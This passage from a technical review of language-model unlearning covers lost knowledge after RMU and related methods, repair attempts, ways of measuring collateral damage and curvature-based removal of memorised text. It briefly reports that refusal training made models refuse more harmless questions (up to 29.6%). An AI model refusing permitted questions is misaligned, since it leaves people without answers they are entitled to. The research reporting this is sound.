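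They applied it to a version of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about values and personality, none of 135 descriptions passed the test. On prompts asking for factual completions about people and other entities, about 10 of 50 passed. The unlearned model more often left blanks, gave vague answers or assigned people the wrong roles. The effect was mild. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the judge averaged 0.59 with the descriptions that passed. For comparison, directly editing ten facts in another model produced 41 valid descriptions on the personality prompts and 37 on the factual ones.

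Pope and colleagues warn that their method may miss rare failures because it examines typical answers. The reinforcement-learning search finds rare failures but can't measure how rare they are. The two studies' results don't conflict, because they tested different unlearning methods on different subjects.

### Lost knowledge or a triggered breakdown

The questions that the search found for RMU included a harmless one about how virology relates to molecular biology, medicine and biochemistry. After unlearning, Zephyr gave a reply that began "In- Nomen, the ac (A) to" and did not form a sentence.

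The word "virology" alone could cause this failure by triggering RMU's scrambling of the activations, even if the model still had the facts and reasoning needed to answer. In that case, we couldn't infer from the failure that the model had lost knowledge.

The grades fit this hypothesis. On the 105 keyword questions, the unlearned model averaged 4.5, down from 7.8. But 48 of its answers got the lowest grade of 1, so the other 57 must have averaged about 7.4. Most answers therefore either got the lowest grade or stayed nearly as good as before. If RMU had erased part of the model's knowledge of biology, we would expect more answers in between, fluent but vague or wrong. Negative preference optimisation did cause more of this partial damage. Its answers above the lowest grade averaged only 4.9, compared with an original average of 7.3 for the whole set.

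Some of the other failures look more like breakdowns than forgetting. When asked how to wash one's hands, the model trained with gradient ascent correctly recommended soap, or a sanitiser with at least 60% alcohol, and then repeated the word "here" over and over. It clearly still had the relevant knowledge. The model trained with LLMU, which uses random answers, failed differently, answering a question about losing weight with a remark about sugarcane in Cuba.

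The closest support for the trigger hypothesis comes from models that process images as well as text. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reused the phrasing of harmful answers in the forget set, such as a step-by-step format or an instruction to "fill A with B", in prompts about harmless subjects such as cooking and gardening. After RMU, the average grade of LLaVA-1.5-7B on these prompts fell from 7.17 to 1.47, while its scores on two of three general benchmarks held up. The prompts shared no subject matter with the forget set, so a loss of hazardous facts can't explain the drop. The phrasing may have triggered it, although the model could also have lost some of its general ability to write instructions.

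Context can also determine whether a model uses a particular word. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, made Llama-3.1-8B unlearn answers to 100 harmful requests. For a harmful request outside that set, the probability that the model would begin its answer with "Here", a usual way to introduce a list, fell from 0.23 to less than one in ten billion. For a question about business etiquette in Japan, the probability stayed at 0.93.

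Other losses look more like missing facts. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Eraser*, used gradient ascent to make Llama-2-7B unlearn bomb-making, then asked it what potassium nitrate is used for. The original model listed nine uses, including fertiliser, food preservation and photography. The unlearned model replied in fluent English that the compound had several medical and industrial applications, but named none of them and advised the user to follow professional instructions. It may have lost the facts or become more cautious about the substance.

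A more direct test of the trigger hypothesis would be to ask for the same facts without the suspect vocabulary, for example by describing viruses in everyday words. If the model then answered correctly, it must have kept the facts. *Probing Knowledge Holes* doesn't include such a test, so the hypothesis remains plausible but unconfirmed for RMU.

### Attempts at repair

*Probing Knowledge Holes* tries to repair the damage, but only in the model unlearned with LLMU. The first method fine-tuned the unlearned model on the holes already found, either with ordinary training or by training it to match the original model's output probabilities. The second started again from the original model, with 600 searched questions and 100 keyword questions in the retain set, and was repeated for three rounds. Each repair was followed by a new search.

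| Repair | Harmful answers | Keyword questions with lowest grade | Newly searched questions with lowest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 38.5% | 89.4% |
| Ordinary training on the holes | 10% | 0% | 65.5% |
| Matching the original model | 90% | 0% | 15.0% |
| Larger role for holes in the retain set, round 1 | 0% | 8.1% | 87.1% |
| The same, round 2 | 0% | 65.2% | 94.9% |
| The same, round 3 | 0% | 27.6% | 91.7% |

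Fine-tuning fully restored performance on the keyword questions but brought harmful answers back. Changing the retain set kept harmful answers at zero, but new searches still found many losses. The researchers call this an "onion effect" and conclude that there is a persistent trade-off between removing harmful content and preserving useful knowledge.

Both kinds of fine-tuning restored the keyword answers to about their original quality, but one brought back 10% of the harmful answers and the other brought back 90%. Restoring the harmless answers therefore didn't require bringing back most of the harmful ones, so the trade-off doesn't prove that harmless and harmful knowledge are entangled in the model, though they could be. Since the repair questions were supposed to be harmless, the return of harmful answers also suggests that LLMU had suppressed much of the underlying information rather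 than removed it.

The results for the retain set are also hard to interpret. After unlearning, the model still got a grade below 2 on 62% of the 600 searched questions that the researchers had added to the set. If a method can't preserve the answers it trains the model to keep, its failure on other questions is weak evidence that those answers can't be preserved. Some of the failures found after a repair may also have existed before it, because each search selects for failures, whether or not they are new. Grading the same questions on the earlier model would have shown which failures were new.

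### Entanglement or a blunt method

Several results suggest that much of the damage came from the method. By step 600 of the LLMU run, the share of harmful answers had fallen to 4% (two of 50), and only 0.6% of the keyword questions got the lowest grade. By step 740, the model gave no harmful answers, but 38.5% of the keyword questions got the lowest grade. Almost all of this damage appeared as the last two harmful answers were removed, which looks more like the result of too much unlearning training than an effect of forgetting the subject. Stopping early would not have avoided every failure, though, because the search found some at step 400, when 54% of the answers were still harmful.

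The researchers also repeated LLMU three times with a lower learning rate, updating all the weights. The average grade on keyword questions fell from 7.3 to 5.2, and the standard deviation rose from 0.1 to 2.1. Most of this variation probably came from random differences between training runs. If harmless answers depended on the harmful knowledge in some fixed way, the damage would probably have been more consistent.

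As a control, Lu and colleagues replaced the harmful answers in the forget set with random sequences of tokens. Gradient ascent on this random text lowered Llama-2's average on seven benchmarks from 63.6% to 61.7%, slightly more than gradient ascent on the harmful answers did (62.2%). It also reduced the success rate of one jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, from 19.6% to 5.4%. Unlearning can therefore damage general ability even when the forgotten text shares no subject with the benchmarks, and a damaged model may seem safer only because it follows instructions less well.

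Lu and colleagues' method, Eraser, adds harmless questions about the substances and other entities named in the harmful answers, and trains the model to keep its original answers to them. It also trains the model to keep refusing harmful requests, and limits how far gradient ascent can go. The benchmark average returned to 63.8%, and the jailbreak succeeded only 0.6% of the time. Training on refusals alone brought the average back to 63.4%, even though refusals teach a model almost nothing about entities such as potassium nitrate. Most of the damage that these benchmarks measured was therefore probably not a loss of facts about entities, although Lu and colleagues believed that gradient ascent mainly harms a model's understanding of them. The differences are small, however, and Lu and colleagues did not check whether the repaired model had lost other abilities.

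The clearest contrary evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose Safe Unlearning method combines a form of negative preference optimisation with training on refusals and on 1,000 ordinary conversations. To check for collateral damage, they used GPT-4o to write 100 harmless questions that drew on knowledge related to the harmful answers, such as how cash machines work or what legal uses a virtual private network has. After unlearning, Llama-3.1 still gave detailed and useful answers to 97% of them, and Mistral to 99%. In *Probing Knowledge Holes*, by contrast, 31.7% of keyword questions got the lowest grade after negative preference optimisation. The questions, training data and settings all differed, so we can't tell from the comparison which change helped, but Zhang and colleagues' results do show that a related method can leave neighbouring knowledge usable.

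The refusal training may be part of the reason, because it gives the model something to say in place of the harmful answer. Without it, Zhang and colleagues' models answered harmful requests with strings such as "useruseruser". But it also made the models refuse more harmless questions that sounded alarming. The share refused rose from 4.0% to 29.6% on Llama-3.1, but only from 2.8% to 7.2% on Mistral. Some of the collateral damage was therefore unnecessary refusals, which ordinary questions about cash machines would not reveal.

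### Newer methods for protecting neighbouring knowledge

You et al. tried to protect general patterns of language directly. Their method finds the strongest directions of variation in a reference model's activations, which they take to represent grammar and phrasing, and filters them out before computing the forget loss. It also trains the model to predict the ordinary words in forget-set answers while masking the words that carry the harmful content. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, this brought the average grade on harmless prompts back to 7.07, close to the original 7.17, and the model produced no harmful answers. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, it kept the harmless answers intact, but the rate of harmful answers rose from 17% to 80%. They suggest that the smaller model had too few dimensions to separate phrasing from content, and that the filter treated the model's refusals as a general pattern. Whether phrasing and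 harmful content can be separated may therefore depend on the model.

In October 2026, Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, proposed a geometric form of protection. The method runs harmless questions that closely resemble hazardous ones through the model and finds the directions that account for most of their activations, usually 95%. If the columns of a matrix $V$ hold these directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, then

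$$P = I - VV^{\top}$$

removes them from any activation. The method replaces each proposed change to the weights, $\Delta W$, with $\Delta W P$. An activation $h$ that lies entirely within the protected directions can be written as $Vc$, so

$$\Delta W P h = \Delta W (Vc - VV^{\top}Vc) = 0,$$

and the change has no effect on it. In the layers that Ronchetti edited in four small models, the protected directions took up only 8% of the dimensions on average.

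After this treatment, Qwen3.5-4B complied with 3.9% of hazardous requests, down from 22.5%, and still complied with all 519 of their harmless counterparts. The second result is weak evidence about knowledge holes because the measure records only whether the model complied or refused, not the quality of its answer. In another model, Granite-4.2-3B, compliance with harmless requests stayed at 99.8% while the MMLU score fell from 52.4% to 32.3%.

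The method also removed little knowledge from most of the models. Qwen's score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%, and Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers models towards refusing. Granite lost 77% of its above-chance score on those questions, but it also lost 73% of its above-chance score on MMLU. RMU had been far better at lowering Zephyr's WMDP score while preserving its MMLU score, though Ronchetti did not test RMU on the same models.

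The 92% of dimensions left free don't show that hazardous knowledge is separable, because the model may represent hazardous text mostly within the directions it uses for the harmless counterparts. Protecting those directions would then also protect the hazardous knowledge. The small losses on three of the four models would fit this explanation, but they could also arise because Ronchetti edited only the last quarter of the layers, after much of the model's factual recall may have happened.

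## Measuring how damage spreads from one subject to others

The searches for knowledge holes found failures close to the forget set and, for some methods, far from it. They couldn't show how quickly damage falls off with distance, because they favoured questions the models failed. In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) more systematically made language models unlearn 100 sets of ordinary Wikipedia text, then tested each model on the text it was meant to forget, on related text and on unrelated text.

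### One hundred forget sets

Su and colleagues split Wikipedia articles into passages and used a small embedding model to convert each passage into a vector, so that passages with similar content ended up close together. A clustering algorithm found ten groups of passages on related topics, which they treated as domains. From each domain they drew ten forget sets of 50 passages, each with a separate retain set and evaluation set of the same size.

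They unlearned each forget set in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with three methods, for a total of 600 runs. The methods were gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation and UNDIAL, which lowers the model's score for each token to be forgotten and trains the model to reproduce the adjusted predictions.

The measure of damage was the model's perplexity on a text after unlearning, divided by its perplexity on the same text before. For Llama under gradient ascent, this ratio averaged 5.20 on the forget set, 3.80 on other text from the same domain and 2.42 on text from the other nine domains. Gradient ascent damaged Qwen more, with a ratio of 12.85 on the forget set. The other two methods did far less damage, with ratios between 1.05 and 1.65 on the forget set. In all six combinations of model and method, the average damage was greatest on the forget set and smallest on the other domains.

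The domains are more cleanly separated than subjects usually are, because Su and colleagues discarded passages that fitted no cluster. The runs also overlap, since the median domain has 346 passages and ten forget sets of 50 must therefore share some passages in at least half the domains. The damage varied between forget sets, but it is unclear by how much. Su and colleagues report a factor of 2.15, but they give the same figure for the gap between the forget set and distant text (5.20/2.42), so one of the two may be a mistake.

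### The collateral damage ratio

A model that forgets its target more thoroughly will usually suffer more elsewhere as well. To compare runs of different strengths, Su and colleagues define a *collateral damage ratio* for a forget set $f$ and an evaluation set $e$:

$$\rho_{f,e} = \frac{\log\left(\text{PPL}_e^{\text{after}} / \text{PPL}_e^{\text{before}}\right)}{\log\left(\text{PPL}_f^{\text{after}} / \text{PPL}_f^{\text{before}}\right)}$$

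Perplexity (PPL) is the exponential of the loss, so this is the rise in loss on the evaluation set divided by the rise in loss on the forget set. A ratio of 0 means that the evaluation set escaped damage, and a ratio of 1 means that it suffered as much as the target. For Llama under gradient ascent, the averages give

$$\frac{\log 3.80}{\log 5.20} = \frac{1.335}{1.649} \approx 0.81 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\log 2.42}{\log 5.20} = \frac{0.884}{1.649} \approx 0.54$$

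for the same domain and for other domains. These two numbers are an illustration and not the paper's own averages. Su and colleagues calculated the ratio for each pair of sets, and an average of many ratios generally differs from the ratio of two averages.

By this measure, gradient ascent was hardly selective, since it harmed performance on unrelated text more than half as much as on the target text. The ratio is less reliable for the gentler methods. If perplexity on the forget set rises by only 5%, the denominator is about 0.05, and a small random change in either term can change the ratio a lot.

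### Separating general damage from loss of knowledge

A rise in perplexity doesn't show that a model has lost facts, so Su and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions based on the passages. They asked Llama these questions before and after gradient ascent, without showing it the passages. The perplexity ratios they report alongside the answers are slightly lower than those above. The "rise in loss" column is the logarithm of the ratio.

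| Text | Perplexity ratio | Rise in loss | Correct answers | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 1.60 | 61.4% → 52.1% | 9.3 |
| Same domain | 3.49 | 1.25 | 57.9% → 54.3% | 3.6 |
| Other domains | 2.31 | 0.84 | 59.0% → 56.2% | 2.9 |

The drops follow the same order as the perplexity ratios, but they are much smaller than one might expect from a fivefold rise in perplexity. After unlearning, Llama still answered more than half the questions about the passages it was meant to forget.

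Subtraction gives a rough idea of where the target's loss came from. Text from other domains lost 2.9 points, which we can treat as general damage. Text from the target's domain lost 0.7 points more, and the target itself lost another 5.7. On this reading, general damage accounts for 31% of the target's loss, being in the same domain for 8%, and being in the forget set for 61%.

The subtraction is valid only if general damage was equally large everywhere, the three effects simply add up, and the three sets of questions were equally easy to disrupt. The sets' similar starting scores make the last condition plausible, but a question that Llama barely got right is easier to disrupt than one it answered confidently, and one set may contain more of these than another. The 0.7 points for the domain are small enough to be noise.

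The same subtraction gives a different result for the loss. General damage accounts for 52% of the rise on the forget set, the domain for 26% and the target itself for only 22%. This is probably because perplexity counts every token, including punctuation, common words and standard encyclopaedia phrasing, whereas the questions test particular facts. Gradient ascent penalises all these tokens alike. *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (Wan, Ramakrishna et al., 2025) found that excluding some of the forget set's tokens from unlearning preserved much more of a model's performance on the retain set. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek et al., 2026) got a similar benefit by concentrating the unlearning on informative words. Much of the apparent spread of damage from one subject's knowledge to another's may therefore be damage to language that both subjects use.

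Gradient ascent without a retain set also overstates how much general damage unlearning has to cause, because its objective has no retain term to penalise damage outside the target subject. Su and colleagues give this as the reason it did so much more harm than the other methods. *CURaTE* (2026), which compares what different methods require, notes that negative preference optimisation normally includes a retain term.

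But the three methods differ in other ways, and the gentler two also forgot much less, so Su and colleagues' comparison can't isolate the effect of the retain set. In TOFU, the experiment with invented authors, Maini and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running gradient ascent with and without a retain term, and they got better results with the term. The ratio of 2.42 on unrelated text is therefore better evidence about plain gradient ascent than about how closely different subjects depend on one another in Llama.

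### Predicting damage from the texts

Su and colleagues also tried to predict the collateral damage ratio before doing any unlearning. They described each pair of forget set and evaluation set with 80 features, including the length of the passages, the variety of their vocabulary and the distance between the two sets' average embeddings. They set aside one of the ten domains and trained three standard kinds of regression on the other nine, leaving out one at a time as a test. In these tests, the best regression explained between 53% and 87% of the variation in damage, depending on the model and the unlearning method. It explained between 58% and 89% on the domain they had set aside.

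Distance between the average embeddings was the strongest predictor, with less damage to sets that were further apart. For gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation on Llama, predictions from average embeddings alone ranked the pairs less accurately than predictions from the full set of features. For UNDIAL, the two were about equally accurate. The paper gives conflicting rank correlations for the full set of features on UNDIAL, 0.86 to 0.90 in one place and 0.59 in another, apparently for the same test.

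The features came from the texts and the separate embedding model, so the predictor had no information about how Llama or Qwen stores anything. Its success shows that damage follows similarities in the data. This is only indirect evidence about the unlearned models, because it requires only that they process similar texts in similar ways, as any competent language model does. Some useful features had little to do with subject matter. For example, forget sets with longer passages tended to do more damage, perhaps because they gave the model more text to unlearn.

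*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) provides more direct evidence by measuring distances between the model's own representations of the texts. Here too, retained examples closer to the forget set were damaged more. This links the damage to the model's internal representations, although texts with similar representations usually also read alike.

### Why damage falls with distance

Damage can fall off with distance even in a model that has no subjects to organise. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, proved this for linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each feature of an example by a weight and adding up the results. They fitted the weights to a set of examples and then applied gradient ascent to one of them, with features $x_f$. As a baseline, they used a model refitted without that example. For a retained example with features $x_q$, the expected extra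 squared error is approximately

$$\langle x_q, x_f\rangle^2 \; c \; \sigma^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the amount of noise in the data and $c$ depends on the forgotten example and on the number and size of the steps. The inner product $\langle x_q, x_f\rangle$ measures how far the two examples point in the same direction. It appears because each step of gradient ascent adds some multiple of $x_f$ to the weights, which changes the prediction for $x_q$ by the same multiple of $\langle x_q, x_f\rangle$. If all the feature vectors have length 1, a retained example with an inner product of 0.9 suffers nine times as much extra error as one with 0.3 (0.81 against 0.09).

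Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, derive a related result for neural networks. Suppose a change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights moves the representation $z_i$ of one prompt by $\Delta z_i$. If the network is smooth enough, the representation $z_j$ of another prompt must move by at least

$$\lVert\Delta z_j\rVert \ge \lVert\Delta z_i\rVert - L\,\lVert z_j - z_i\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert,$$

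where $L$ limits how sharply the network's response to a change in its weights can vary between prompts. Very close neighbours therefore have to move. Beyond a certain distance the right-hand side falls to zero or below, and the result no longer guarantees any movement. As Dahal and colleagues point out, this holds for any change to the weights, including ordinary fine-tuning.

So the decay of damage with distance is weak evidence that a model keeps its subjects in separate places. Which texts are neighbours is more informative, because a language model learns its representations, whereas the features in a linear regression are given. Su and colleagues found that domains differed in this respect. Unlearning some domains caused wider damage, and others were more easily damaged when a different domain was unlearned.

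If these patterns reflected how a particular model organises its knowledge, they should differ between models. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this for hazardous biology in *RippleBench*. They reduced the WMDP biology questions to 584 topics, found up to 1,000 of the nearest Wikipedia articles for each topic, and had a language model write 352,961 multiple-choice questions about the articles. Eight unlearning methods all lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy most on articles close to the target, but the losses changed with distance in different ways. With ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly as distance increased, while two other methods caused steep losses at every distance.

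Rinberg and colleagues repeated ELM on three other models and RMU on one of them. Each method's curve stayed nearly the same, and they conclude that the spread of damage is a property of the method. This is the most natural reading, since changing the method altered the curve and changing the model barely did. But all four models learned from similar text, mostly in English, and may have organised their knowledge of biology in much the same way. If so, the curves would match even if they depended on that organisation.

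Performance fell much more on the original WMDP questions than on new questions about the closest topics. Rinberg and colleagues infer that current methods suppress particular phrasings and leave the underlying concepts mostly intact. This can't be the whole explanation for RMU, whose biology forget set consisted of scientific papers, not the test questions. The new questions cover encyclopaedia facts that Llama knew well, and well-learned facts may withstand more damage.

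The distances in *RippleBench* are also imperfect because they come from an embedding model, which is influenced by wording as well as subject. The nearest neighbour it found for Agent Orange, the herbicide used in the Vietnam War, was an album of the same name, followed by a food dye called Citrus Red 2.

### Similar wording and overlapping representations

In TOFU, performance also fell more on material closer to the forget set. It fell most on the other invented authors, less on real authors, and least on general facts. Maini and colleagues took this as a sign of "knowledge entanglement". But the retained invented authors had more in common with the forgotten ones than their subject. GPT-4 had written both sets of questions from the same instructions, and the model had learned both in the same short fine-tuning, long after it learned about real authors. Any of these similarities could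 explain the ordering.

The drop in performance on real authors may not have been entirely a loss of knowledge, either. As unlearning went on, the model's written answers overlapped less with the correct ones, but the probability it gave to the correct answer, compared with the wrong options, did not fall in the same way. The model may have become worse at producing correct answers while still being able to distinguish them from wrong ones.

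Later studies suggest that the damage depends heavily on wording. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, made models forget particular people and other entities, then compared the losses on several kinds of retained question. Losses were larger on questions with the same sentence structure as the forgotten ones than on questions about related entities or the same domain. Adding questions with that structure to the retain set protected them, and it protected the other kinds of question at least about as well as adding those other kinds did. If a model were losing its knowledge of a subject, we would expect retained questions on that subject to help most.

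*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) includes a similar test, with questions that follow the forget set's template but concern someone unrelated, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres. These questions, along with others at various distances in meaning, revealed losses that an earlier evaluation had missed. That evaluation had measured retention on the same questions used in training, and Dolgova and Stich's theory suggests why this can mislead. In their simple classifier, which unlearned by training on random labels, further training on the whole retain set could correct every error on that set but still leave errors on new examples nearby.

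*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that texts with similar syntax can have similar representations, and that training on them can change the weights in similar directions, even when they share no topic. So two subjects can look entangled because the researchers asked about both in the same way. An experiment that varied wording and subject independently could separate the two effects, but neither Su and colleagues' domains nor TOFU's four sets of questions do this.

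Representations may also overlap because a network that has to represent more things than it has dimensions can use directions that partly coincide, which researchers call *superposition*. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* that unlearning also damaged other knowledge whose internal representations overlapped with those of the target. They argue that this knowledge need not be related to the target in meaning. The damage is good evidence that overlap matters, but weaker evidence that the overlap was unrelated to meaning. If they are right, a test that covers only related subjects will miss some of the damage.

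### Entanglement and the survival of forgotten facts

Connections between facts may also affect whether the target itself disappears. Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, studied this with two subjects, the Harry Potter books and US senators from 2000 to 2010. For each subject they built a graph that links two people, places or other entities if they appear together in the source text. The Harry Potter graph has 1,296 entities and 35,922 links. They then gave every prompt an entanglement score:

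$$\sum_{n} \text{freq}(n) \times 0.85^{\,\text{hops}(n)}$$

Here $\text{freq}(n)$ is the number of times the prompt mentions entity $n$, and $\text{hops}(n)$ is the number of links between $n$ and the nearest of the subject's central figures. A prompt that names one central figure and one character two links from the nearest central figure scores $1 + 0.85^2$, or about 1.72.

Before unlearning, four models with 2.7 to 13 billion weights recalled facts more often when the prompt had a higher score, with average correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. Shah and colleagues then compared two unlearning methods. The first trains the model to give generic continuations in place of the specific facts, and it weakened the correlations to between 0.16 and 0.33. The second combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set. It made the correlations negative, between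 −0.14 and −0.25, which means the best-connected facts had become slightly less likely to survive than the others.

Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share more weights with other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent updates those weights repeatedly. The generic continuations, they suggest, change the output but not how the model retrieves the fact. The reversal occurred in all eight combinations of subject and model, and recall also moved in the predicted direction when the researchers changed the scores directly by rewriting prompts. However, the effect is weak, accounting for only 2% to 6% of the variation in recall. The score also rises with the number of names in a prompt, so it partly measures how many hints the model gets.

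They then trained a predictor to estimate whether a model would recall a fact, and its AUC on held-out prompts was 0.834. AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The graph measure explains only part of this result, because the predictor also used the unlearning method, model size, subject and prompt style. A third of the responses came from the original models, so the AUC reflects ordinary recall as well as recall after unlearning. When Shah and colleagues trained a simpler version on one subject and tested it on the other, its AUC fell from 0.799 to between 0.65 and 0.69.

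Three other graph measures each correlated with the entanglement score at 0.97 or above, but each had an AUC of only about 0.51 on its own. This is probably because the results pooled both methods with the original models, and well-connected facts were more likely than others to survive one method but less likely to survive the other.

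## Removing memorised material and testing what happens to reasoning

The experiments so far all started from a chosen subject, and similarities in wording made it hard to tell how models store it. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, started from the weights instead. They removed the parts that few inputs rely on, hoping to stop a language model from reciting its training data word for word, and then tested what else it had lost. The model almost stopped reciting. It also got worse at recalling facts and at arithmetic, but it solved logic puzzles about as well as before.

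The model was OLMo-2 7B, whose training data are public, so researchers can check whether a passage it produces really came from them.

### What curvature measures

*Curvature* is how sharply the loss rises when someone nudges the weights in a given direction, where a direction means a fixed pattern of changes to many weights at once. Near the end of training the loss is close to a minimum, so a small nudge of size $\varepsilon$ along a direction $d$ raises it by about

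$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\, d^{\top} H d,$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The curvature along $d$ is $d^{\top} H d$.

The curvature on a single memorised passage is often very high in some direction, because a slight change to the weights can make the model lose the exact wording. But each passage tends to have its own direction, so that direction's curvature can be low when averaged over many texts. Suppose we measure curvature on 1,000 texts. A direction that matters to only one memorised passage might have a curvature of 100 on that passage and 0 on the rest, which averages to 0.1. A direction that the model uses for all the texts, with a curvature of 1 on each, has an average of 1 and so ranks higher.

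In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) tested this account in networks small enough to need fewer approximations. Average curvature could separate memorised from general material, but only in some layers and with suitable data. They first made an image classifier memorise 500 images of random noise with random labels. When they kept only the 45 or so directions of highest average curvature in its first layer, the classifier did nearly as well as before on ordinary images but recognised fewer than 30% of the noise images. In the last layer, no cut-off separated the two. In another version, 10% of the training images had wrong labels. Ranking directions across the whole network worked when they measured curvature on correctly labelled images, but not when they included the wrong labels.

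### How the edit works

The Hessian of a large weight matrix is too big to compute, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. They ran about 20 million tokens through the model. For each matrix $W$ they recorded the activations $a$ going in and the gradients $g$ at the output, which measure how the loss responds to changes in that output. They averaged over tokens to get two covariance matrices, $A = \mathbb{E}[aa^{\top}]$ and $G = \mathbb{E}[gg^{\top}]$.

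The eigenvectors of $A$, written $v_j$, are directions in the input, and each eigenvalue $\mu_j$ measures how strongly typical activations point that way. The eigenvectors $u_i$ of $G$ are directions in the output, and $\lambda_i$ measures how sensitive the loss is to each. Any weight matrix is a sum of components that each read one input direction and write one output direction:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^{\top} W v_j.$$

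The estimated curvature of a component is $\lambda_i \mu_j$, so it is high only if inputs often use the component and the loss depends on what it writes. The edit sorts the components by this product, keeps them from the top until they account for 60% of the total, and deletes the rest:

$$W_{\text{edited}} = \sum_{(i,j)\in S} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^{\top},$$

where $S$ is the set of pairs it keeps. Merullo and colleagues applied this to two matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25, out of 32. Both belong to the part of the layer that processes each token separately.

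Unlike the unlearning methods described so far, the edit involves no further training and has no retain term, so the model had no chance to rebuild its reasoning. Its survival is therefore more informative here than it would be after RMU. However, the researchers searched for layers and a cut-off that reduced recitation while preserving general performance, which may partly explain why reasoning survived.

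### What the model lost and kept

To test recitation, Merullo and colleagues gave the model the start of a passage it had memorised and checked whether it continued word for word. They then ran a range of standard benchmarks. As a share of the original score, the edited model kept:

- 95–106% on logical reasoning
- 93–99% on questions that came with a source
- 74–86% on factual recall without a source
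- 66–74% on mathematics
- 3–16% on memorised text

The table shows some of the raw scores, in per cent. BSN (BalancedSubnet) is a rival method that Sakarvadia and colleagues proposed in *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* (2025). It uses examples of memorised text to learn which individual weights to switch off.

| Test | Original | Curvature edit | Share kept | BSN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
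| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 106% | 75.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, average of 27 tasks | 49.9 | 47.5 | 95% | 46.3 |
| TriviaQA with an article | 76.0 | 72.0 | 95% | 70.8 |
| TriviaQA without one | 78.0 | 64.8 | 83% | 76.6 |
| PopQA, facts without a source | 80.7 | 59.8 | 74% | 77.9 |
| GSM8K, mathematical word problems | 67.5 | 44.7 | 66% | 61.0 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 40% | 27.2 |
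| Memorised historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 16% | 60.0 |
| Memorised training passages | 99.9 | 3.4 | 3% | 6.0 |

The trivia questions in TriviaQA give the best comparison of recall with and without a source. The original model did about equally well with and without the relevant Wikipedia article, so a difference in difficulty can't easily explain why the edit lowered its score by 4.0 points with the article and 13.2 without. The article hadn't helped the original model, but it raised the edited model's score by 7 points, presumably because the edited model could look up answers that the original had remembered.

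The edit reduced accuracy most on rare facts. Across 26 kinds of fact, accuracy on common ones, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points at most, while accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78% of its original value. The ordering by frequency is rough, because Merullo and colleagues took it from an earlier OLMo model with different training data. Still, the pattern matches Bullinaria's small networks, in which frequent items outlasted rare ones, and it follows almost directly from how the edit works. A fact that hardly appears in 20 million tokens adds almost nothing to the average curvature, however the model stores it. Low curvature therefore indicates rare use in this sample, which is not quite the same as memorisation.

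The arithmetic losses could be narrow. In one GSM8K problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston, and the task is to find the total. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly worked out 80 and 160, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220, where the original got 260. Most of the edited model's answers differed more from the original's, but here the edit changed only the final sum.

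The damage to arithmetic also accounts for most of the drop on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Scores fell 17.6 points on multistep arithmetic and 22.8 points on counting objects. The average across the other 25 tasks fell only from 50.2% to 49.2%.

### Whether general damage explains the pattern

The edit did some general damage, raising the model's perplexity on ordinary text from 19.04 to 22.84, but that much damage doesn't always cause large losses in facts and arithmetic. BSN is a useful control for whether these abilities are the first to decline when a model gets worse. It raised perplexity slightly more, to 23.59, but lowered the model's score by only 1.4 points on TriviaQA without an article and 2.0 points on multistep arithmetic. Counting is a partial exception, since BSN lowered that score by 16.8 points.

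The two edited copies also meet Shallice's stricter test for a double dissociation. The BSN copy scored 11.8 points higher than the curvature copy on TriviaQA when no article was supplied, while the curvature copy scored 14.0 points higher on a task about the natural order of adjectives. But BSN didn't remove the ability to do logic, since its copy did about as well as the original on puzzles about ordering three, five or seven objects. Its other losses may come from the copy breaking down, because it often repeated the word "measure" over and over when a text looked memorised, and sometimes when it didn't.

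Some of the evidence that logic survived is weaker than it looks, because the original model already scored close to chance on four of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks. Three of them involve tracking three, five or seven objects as people swap them, and the model scored 34.8%, 20.4% and 15.2%. On the fourth, formal fallacies, which has two possible answers, it scored 54.0%. These scores had little room to fall. Scores on other tasks did have room, but the edited model held steady on web of lies, a test of who is telling the truth (82.4% to 82.8%), and gained 4.4 points on ordering three objects.

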